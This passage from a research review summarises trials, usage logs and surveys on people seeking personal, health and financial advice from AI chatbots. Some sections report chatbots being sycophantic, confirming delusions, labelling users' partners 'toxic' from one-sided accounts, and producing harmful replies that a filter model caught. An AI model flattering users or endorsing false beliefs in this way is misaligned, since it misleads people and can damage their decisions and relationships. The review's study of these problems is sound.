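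An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues counted those whose scores on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety rose by at least two points or crossed the threshold for possible illness. About 6 to 8% of people in each group got worse, with no clear difference between personal advice and hobby chat, so the changes may reflect ordinary ups and downs rather than the chatbot's advice. But the participants came from the general population and had only a brief conversation, so the results don't show what happens to someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

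### What a hobby chat can show

The hobby group answered the same questionnaires over the same number of weeks and spent as much time with a friendly chatbot, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem and getting advice about it.

For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. If both kinds of chat had raised well-being equally for weeks, the difference between them would still have been zero. But scores in both groups fell back to their starting level, which makes a lasting shared benefit unlikely. A group with no conversation would have shown whether scores would have stayed at that level without a chat.

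Hobby chat is also a demanding comparison for mood, because someone who spends 20 minutes discussing a failing relationship will probably feel worse than someone who spends them discussing gardening, whoever they talk to. Talking to a friend or counsellor might produce the same short-term difference. The trial didn't test either, so it does not show that people should take their problems to a human instead.

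One conversation is unlikely to change a measure as broad as well-being. A chatbot might help someone word a successful request for a pay rise, but their well-being score may not visibly change, because it also covers sleep, anxiety and life satisfaction. To find such benefits, researchers would have to ask participants what happened with the specific problem they sought advice about.

### Replies that nobody saw

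The trial's chatbots were safer than the same models would be on their own, because a second model screened their replies. Luettgau and colleagues trained this small LLM on examples of safe and harmful advice graded by clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors. It checked every reply before the participant could see it, and if it flagged a reply as harmful, the system generated a replacement.

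| | 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful replies | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| People who would have seen at least one | 22 (0.96%) | 73 (1.13%) |

These per-conversation rates are low, but people have a very large number of conversations. At 1.13%, about 11,300 of every million similar 20-minute chats would include a potentially harmful reply. The 2025 figure may be too low, because the researchers checked by hand only the replies that the filter had flagged. The filter classified 96% of test examples correctly, so it probably missed some harmful replies.

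Instructing GPT-4o to be safety-conscious did not measurably reduce the number of harmful replies, so the filter was needed to remove them. The filter also limits the conclusions about well-being, because the trial shows only that people did not get worse on average when researchers had removed the worst parts of the advice. An unfiltered chatbot might harm a few people badly without changing the average much, and a trial designed to protect its participants can't measure that harm.

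### Five days of relationship advice

Luettgau and colleagues tested personalisation in a single conversation, but many chatbots now remember previous conversations. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a preregistered trial in which 992 people completed five daily conversations about relationships, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship.

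The researchers compared three chatbots. One had no personal information about the user, one had summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long survey about the user's life, habits and personality. People in the last two groups noticed that the chatbot had more information about them.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it more competent and more useful. Personalisation had no measurable effect on these trends, which seem to have depended more on familiarity with the chatbot or with the study's routine.

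After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups reported lower uptake of the advice than people using the ordinary chatbot. Uptake then rose in every group, fastest among those whose chatbot had the survey profile. The researchers' estimates imply that this group had closed about half of its initial gap with the ordinary chatbot group by the fifth day.

One explanation from Akbulut and colleagues is that people dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This can't explain the result in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, because on the first day there were none to remember. The researchers note in a footnote that both personalised chatbots also had extra instructions for personalising their replies. These may have made the advice less appealing, whatever personal information the chatbot had.

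The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the small increase in advice-following that Luettgau and colleagues found. Their chatbot had people's answers about the problem being discussed, and they asked weeks later what people had done. In the DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues used a survey about people's lives in general and asked about uptake immediately after each chat. Neither trial supports the idea that a chatbot gains great influence simply by knowing more about its user.

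On the last day, Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance directly. Participants had to give plausible alternative uses for a household object, and an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and may be due to chance.

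The chatbot's memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in people's messages grew over the five days in every group, and it grew fastest in the group whose chatbot had memory. People in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing.

Most worryingly, participants who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory said at the end that they were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the survey profile showed no such decline for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and is therefore less likely to replace a person.

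That explanation is speculative, and so is the idea that chatbots caused the decline. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether five days of thinking about relationships would have lowered comfort with human advisers anyway. They also measured only how comfortable participants felt, and didn't check whether they asked their friends for less advice.

Other long trials give mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which personalisation had no effect on social or emotional health but made people more likely to see the AI as a friend. They also cite evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that sycophantic AI makes contact with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

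### Inflation and household spending

A chat can change what people do without teaching them much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied how people respond when they expect prices to rise. In standard economic models, such expectations strongly affect spending and saving, but in practice the effect is much weaker. They hypothesized that many households don't know how to act on their expectations. Someone who believes inflation will be high may still not know whether to buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move money out of a bank account.

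In July 2026 the researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to one of four groups:

| | No chat | Chat with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| No information about inflation | Control group | Up to five minutes on inflation and what it means for their spending and saving |
| Told the actual past inflation rate | Information only | Information and chat |

Information about past inflation changes what people expect in future, so the researchers could see how a change in expectations affected spending, with and without advice. Economists call the strength of this link the pass-through:

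pass-through = change in spending ÷ change in expected inflation

Suppose a household raises its inflation forecast by 2 percentage points and plans to spend 1% more. Its pass-through is 0.5. If an AI's advice to economise leads it to plan to spend 1% less instead, its pass-through is −0.5.

People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. This advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that households may know what will happen but not what to do about it.

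The comparison with no chat makes this good evidence that a short conversation can affect real spending. It is weaker evidence about what caused the change, because a leaflet with the same advice to cut back might have worked as well. A change in spending also doesn't show that people were better off. Cutting back is sensible for a household with credit-card debt, but general advice to economise could cost money for a household that has secure savings and needs a new boiler, because it may do better to buy before prices rise.

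### Investors' real accounts

Trading records avoid the problem of self-report. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses records from an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The records link investors' questions and the AI's answers to the investors' later trades.

After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds, which spread money over many companies, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Baldinger also estimated return loss, the expected return investors give up by holding too few different investments for the risk they take. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among people with less diversified portfolios. If the measure is annual, a 0.43-point reduction is worth about $430 a year to someone with $100,000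 invested.

Baldinger compared changes among investors who adopted the assistant at different times, which removes the influence of anything that affected all of them equally, such as a fall in the market. But the trial was not randomised, and investors chose when to start. An investor who had just decided to move into index funds might have opened the assistant to ask how, and the records would then show a change that would have happened anyway.

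Return loss compares portfolios at the same level of risk, so it also would not show whether the AI had made someone too cautious. King's Business School found that many LLMs' investment advice was too cautious.

Still, the result helps balance the evidence from experiments with planted advice. These investors used a working product that nobody had instructed to mislead them, and they appear to have moved towards what most textbooks recommend. Those with the most room to improve also benefited most.

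### An exercise coach

*Bloom* (Jörke, Genç and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an LLM coach adds anything to a well-designed app that encourages physical activity. In a four-week trial, 54 people used the Bloom app either with or without the LLM.

People in both groups became more active, and the share who met the recommended weekly amount of exercise doubled. Activity did not differ significantly between the versions, but people with the coach reported enjoying exercise more, believing more strongly in its benefits and being kinder to themselves about it.

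The researchers suggest that changes in attitude may come before lasting changes in behaviour. This is possible, but four weeks is too short to test it. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect on activity. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with two groups of 27 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for any exercise programme. Everyone had an app, so activity may have increased partly because people who join an exercise study are ready to exercise.

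### A business mentor in Kenya

Small-business owners' decisions at work also affect their household income. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. They randomly assigned some entrepreneurs to receive an AI mentor, which ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard written business guide. The trial therefore tested whether a chatbot was better than fixed text.

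On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the mentor than with the guide, while those that had been doing poorly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average out to a gain of about 3.5%, which is hard to detect because small businesses' earnings vary so much. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimates were a gain of about 20% and a loss of about 10%.

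In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggested that struggling entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. In a later version, they concluded that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

The latter explanation fits the Oxford medical trial, in which people had trouble picking out the right condition from those the chatbot suggested. It's also possible that the same advice suits a healthy business better than a weak one. A shop with spare cash can afford advertising that brings in customers slowly, but one already short of money may run out before they arrive.

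## Usage logs, interviews and surveys

Most people in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Usage logs, interviews and surveys cover people who chose to ask, so they show what people want advice about, who seeks it and why. Logs can also reveal harm that is too rare for a trial to detect. If something went badly wrong in one conversation in 2,000, a trial with 6,000 conversations would contain about three cases, while a million logged conversations would contain about 500. But nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what they would have done without one.

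### How common advice-seeking is

Estimates of how often people ask chatbots for advice depend on what counts as advice. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. They classified 28% of messages as practical guidance, including the 10% that were tutoring. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. About 52% of messages were "asking", which OpenAI defines as seeking information or advice that helps the user be better informed or make better decisions. That category would include factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, as well as personal decisions, such as whether to leave a husband.

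Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, not requests for facts or general opinions. Roughly 6% of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 qualified. A question about a drug's side effects might not count, even if the person was deciding whether to stop taking it, so the share of conversations that influence a personal decision is probably higher.

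Many people can ask chatbots for guidance even if only a small share of conversations involve it. Among 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The participants were heavy users, with 43% using chatbots several times a day. Still, the 45% figure is compatible with Anthropic's, because a person who starts 50 conversations a week and asks for guidance in 6% of them asks three times a week.

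*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025. Getting advice was the second most common purpose, after searching for information, though the advice category also includes feedback, brainstorming and emotional support. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour of the day.

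### Who asks, and about what

In Anthropic's sample, 27% of requests for guidance concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned a particular person's symptoms or condition, and in about one in seven of those, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an elderly parent. Participants in the Oxford medical trial were told to imagine that they were the patient. A parent describing a toddler's stomach ache has less information than those participants had, because the toddler may not be able to say where it hurts.

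Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, when a doctor is harder to reach. ChatGPT also received more than 580,000 health messages a week in late 2025 from parts of the United States over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Many of these users would realistically otherwise use a search engine or wait, so experiments that compare chatbots with a professional provide little evidence about whether chatbots leave them better off.

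Real questions also differ from the ones in experiments. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed 1,192 patient messages to a health chatbot. Two-thirds were about symptoms, and only 4.3% asked whether, when or where to see a doctor, which is the choice the Oxford trial scored people on. In 81.5% of the conversations, the patient sent only one message, so the chatbot could not learn anything from a follow-up question.

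The mix of ChatGPT users has also changed. Chatterji and colleagues found that early users were disproportionately male, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names now make up over half of users. These figures cover all uses of ChatGPT, not only advice.

### Handing over beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were letting the chatbot think or act for them. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

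The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for each problem. They graded each one as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe | Share of conversations graded severe |
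|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Chatbot supports questionable beliefs | Chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% |
| Distorted value judgements | User regularly asks the chatbot what is right or wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgement | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Distorted actions | User hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% |

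Moderate cases are much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

The chatbot put users' beliefs at risk most often by agreeing too readily, and much less often by making something up. These beliefs were often about what another person was thinking, which the chatbot could not know. In some conversations about romance, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. In others, it wrote complete messages for the user to send, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

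The researchers also graded four conditions that might make people easier to influence: treating the chatbot as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The researchers found potential for disempowerment more often when any of these conditions was more severe. Most trials include few people in such a state.

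### Trend, ratings and regret

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

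The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations may make up a larger share of the remaining complaints. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models and found no clear increase in sycophancy since 2024, which is some evidence that users changed more than models did. But they tested replies to short opening messages, and a model could behave differently after 50 messages from someone in distress.

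Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated approving replies more highly, but harder to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not want extra sycophancy. The logs can't resolve this because they don't show how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

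Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the potential effects had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted a false belief showed no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators and still believed they were right. In the rated conversations, people who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average, while those who had acted against their values gave fewer.

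Users who were misled but satisfied also appear throughout the experiments with planted advice. The logs show that this happens with a working product too, and that it can have serious consequences.

### Sycophancy in requests for guidance

Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of requests for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships make up 12% of the requests, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations (0.12 × 25% = 3%, out of 9%).

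Only 25% of all the models' replies in Cheng and colleagues' study explicitly approved of the user's action, so their 87% endorsement rate overstates the gap with Anthropic's rate. Some of that approval was presumably deserved, whereas Anthropic counted only approval that seemed excessive. Anthropic also studied newer models. However, it used a version of Claude to do the grading, which may be lenient about habits it shares.

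People disagreed with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of the rest. Tomaino and Jung found that people argue less with an AI because they think it can't change its mind. The Claude users may have learned that it can, or they may care more about their own quarrels than about a topic in an experiment.

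Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that imitated this pressure. In difficult test conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

### What text alone cannot establish

No person read most of these conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, one Claude model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grades. That is a loose standard, because "moderate" and "severe" count as agreeing.

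Rates for rare events are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rate for distorted beliefs. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low. The rates are therefore better for comparing topics than for estimating how many people come to harm.

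Experimenters can check this kind of grading more easily than researchers who study usage logs. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a research assistant graded a tenth of the transcripts, and the researchers dropped five measures on which the research assistant and the LLM disagreed too often. Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude's logs in spring 2026, but they could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's logs.

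A transcript leaves out most of the decision, even if it is graded perfectly. A woman who asks a chatbot to word a break-up message may have made up her mind months earlier. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned seeking help elsewhere, but others may have done so without saying it. Regret appears only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it, so the logs probably miss most cases. The logs also have no comparison group, which is needed because people also regret messages they write without a chatbot.

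People can also delegate a task without giving up control of it. A Stanford group that took part in Anthropic's programme analysed about 250,000 conversations and found that over half involved delegating something consequential, meaning that it affected other people or was hard to undo. But the user set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote. These users were more active than the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender. People working on their own letter know what they want it to say and have more reason to care about the result than people answering a researcher's puzzle.

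### Why people choose a chatbot

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven heavy users in South Korea, chosen from 78 survey respondents because they used LLMs for a wide range of everyday decisions. Six checked with a chatbot before speaking in a class or meeting to make sure their comment was appropriate. One asked a chatbot whether she could wear jeans to an academic conference.

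Several people wanted confidence in a choice they already favoured. One woman asked about impulse purchases because she wanted to be told not to buy. A male student asked because he expected the chatbot to say yes, which is why he preferred it to his friends. He was deliberately using its tendency to agree with him, so an experimenter would be wrong to count his purchase as over-reliance.

Interviewees also valued being able to ask without feeling judged, though the chatbot did not always agree with them. When one man described a past conflict with his academic adviser, ChatGPT supported some of his complaints but pointed out that his confrontational reply had broken the conventions of Korean academic life. Some participants worried about losing their ability to solve problems, yet they planned to use LLMs as much as before or more. The interviewees were seven people chosen for heavy use,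 so their answers can't show how common any of this is.

Fear of judgement is also the main theme of *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (Sharmin and Afrin, 2026), a survey of 109 mostly South Asian mothers and pregnant women. Sharmin and Afrin asked whether they avoided asking questions in Facebook parenting groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and preferred LLMs instead. About 41% said yes, 23% maybe and 36% no. Because the question combines avoiding the groups with preferring LLMs, a mother who avoids the groups but doesn't use a chatbot has no accurate answer. The researchers also recruited mainly through Facebook groups, which would miss mothers who had left Facebook.

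The written answers that 20 women added give clearer reasons for the choice than the percentages. One had shouted at her children and wanted help to stop, but expected a group to call her a horrible mother. Another pointed out that a group's administrators can see who wrote an anonymous post. Of the women in joint families or living apart from their husbands, 62% said yes to the main question, compared with 28% of those in nuclear families, perhaps because more relatives might see what they post. These accounts fit the experiments that MIT Sloan describes, in which people stopped preferring a human adviser when they had something embarrassing to reveal.

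### Surveys of use and trust

Surveys can reach people who never appear in a company's logs. The four surveys below asked different groups different questions, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

| Survey | Sample | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2,499 UK adults, representative, around the 2024 election | UK government | Used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote? | 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters |
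| Yun and Bickmore | 297 online workers from several countries, May 2024 | Northeastern University researchers | Used an LLM chatbot for health information in the past year? | 21% |
| Semrush | 2,338 US adults, July 2026 | Marketing software company | Ever bought something based on a chatbot's recommendation? | 57.5% of people who use AI at least occasionally |
| Uswitch | 2,000 UK adults, weighted to be representative, July 2026 | Price comparison company | Ever turned to a chatbot for advice on any of a list of topics? | 43% |

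The Semrush figure comes from *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which also reports that 57.5% had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. Logs can't confirm either number. If a user says that a recommended hotel is too expensive and then stops writing, the transcript doesn't show whether they booked it.

Many people still use a chatbot alongside other sources. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* describes a survey of 2,002 American adults in which 32.6% had asked an LLM about health. Of those, 62% usually went to a search engine first, and 14% went to the LLM first. This supports using web search as a comparison arm in medical trials.

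The polling firm Opinium ran Uswitch's survey online. The survey's 43% figure includes people who asked only about travel, the third most common topic after physical health and money. Opinium asked the 837 people who had sought advice whether they trusted a chatbot on a personal issue "more or less than advice from a friend or family member". Of these, 20% trusted the chatbot more and 45% trusted it less. Uswitch emphasises the 48% who trusted it as much or more.

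Of the adults surveyed, 18% had acted on a chatbot's personal advice at least once "without checking it with anyone else first", as had 40% of those aged 18 to 29. They may still have checked a website, which the question doesn't cover. If everyone who said yes was among the 43% who had sought advice, about four in ten advice-seekers had done this.

### Self-reported harm

Uswitch claims that wrong advice from chatbots has harmed more than five million people in Britain. Opinium asked the 837 advice-seekers whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem"; 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were unsure. Among those who said yes, 30% reported embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. The estimate that 1.3 million people have lost money is therefore based on the answers of about 48 people.

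The 23% figure has no baseline. Advice from friends, doctors and websites also sometimes turns out badly, and Uswitch did not report how many people had suffered from it. The figure would be reassuring if 30% of people said the same of a friend's advice, but alarming if only 5% did. The survey also didn't measure how often good advice had prevented a problem.

The word "ever" also affects the result, because the chance of at least one bad experience grows with use. If advice causes a problem one time in 100, someone who asks every two weeks for a year has a 23% chance of at least one problem. The survey result could therefore come from a chatbot with that low failure rate, or from a much worse one that people consult less often.

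People may also be wrong about the cause. Someone who lost money because the market fell may blame the chatbot, and someone who received bad advice may never realize it was bad, like most of the physicians in the neurocritical care experiment. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than Uswitch's.

### Following advice from different sources

An earlier academic survey suggests more caution. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked people which online sources they had used for health in the past year and what they did with the information from each.

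| Source | Users | Followed the advice | Cross-checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health websites | 203 | 65% | 31% |
| Search engines | 291 | 63% | 49% |
| Health forums | 84 | 58% | 23% |
| Social media | 119 | 50% | 36% |
| LLM chatbots | 63 | 48% | 19% |

The survey included so few chatbot users that the true share who followed the advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. Nearly everyone used search engines, probably more often than chatbots, so they had more chances to follow something they found by searching. The survey also dates from May 2024, when using a chatbot for health was less common.

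The survey's rate is well below the 75% or more of participants who followed personal advice in the UK AI Security Institute's trials. Those participants had just spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own, whereas much of the health information people look up, such as how a medicine works, requires no action. So the two results don't directly contradict each other, but neither shows how often people follow chatbot advice in general.

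Yun and Bickmore interpret their results as a sign that people are more cautious with chatbots. The low rate of cross-checking does not fit that interpretation well, unless people skipped the check because they had already decided to ignore the advice. The low rate is consistent with the car-buying experiment, in which nobody who received a false figure asked about it again.

The findings conflict more clearly on whether people who use chatbots turn less to other people. Over five days in the Google DeepMind trial, users of two of the three chatbots became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. In Uswitch's survey, 21% of advice-seekers said they confided in friends and family more since they began using AI for personal advice, 16% said less and 59% reported no change. The trial had no group without a chatbot. The survey relied on people's memory of how they used to behave,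 and someone who has gradually stopped calling a friend may not have noticed. A life event such as a divorce may also lead someone to talk more to both friends and a chatbot.
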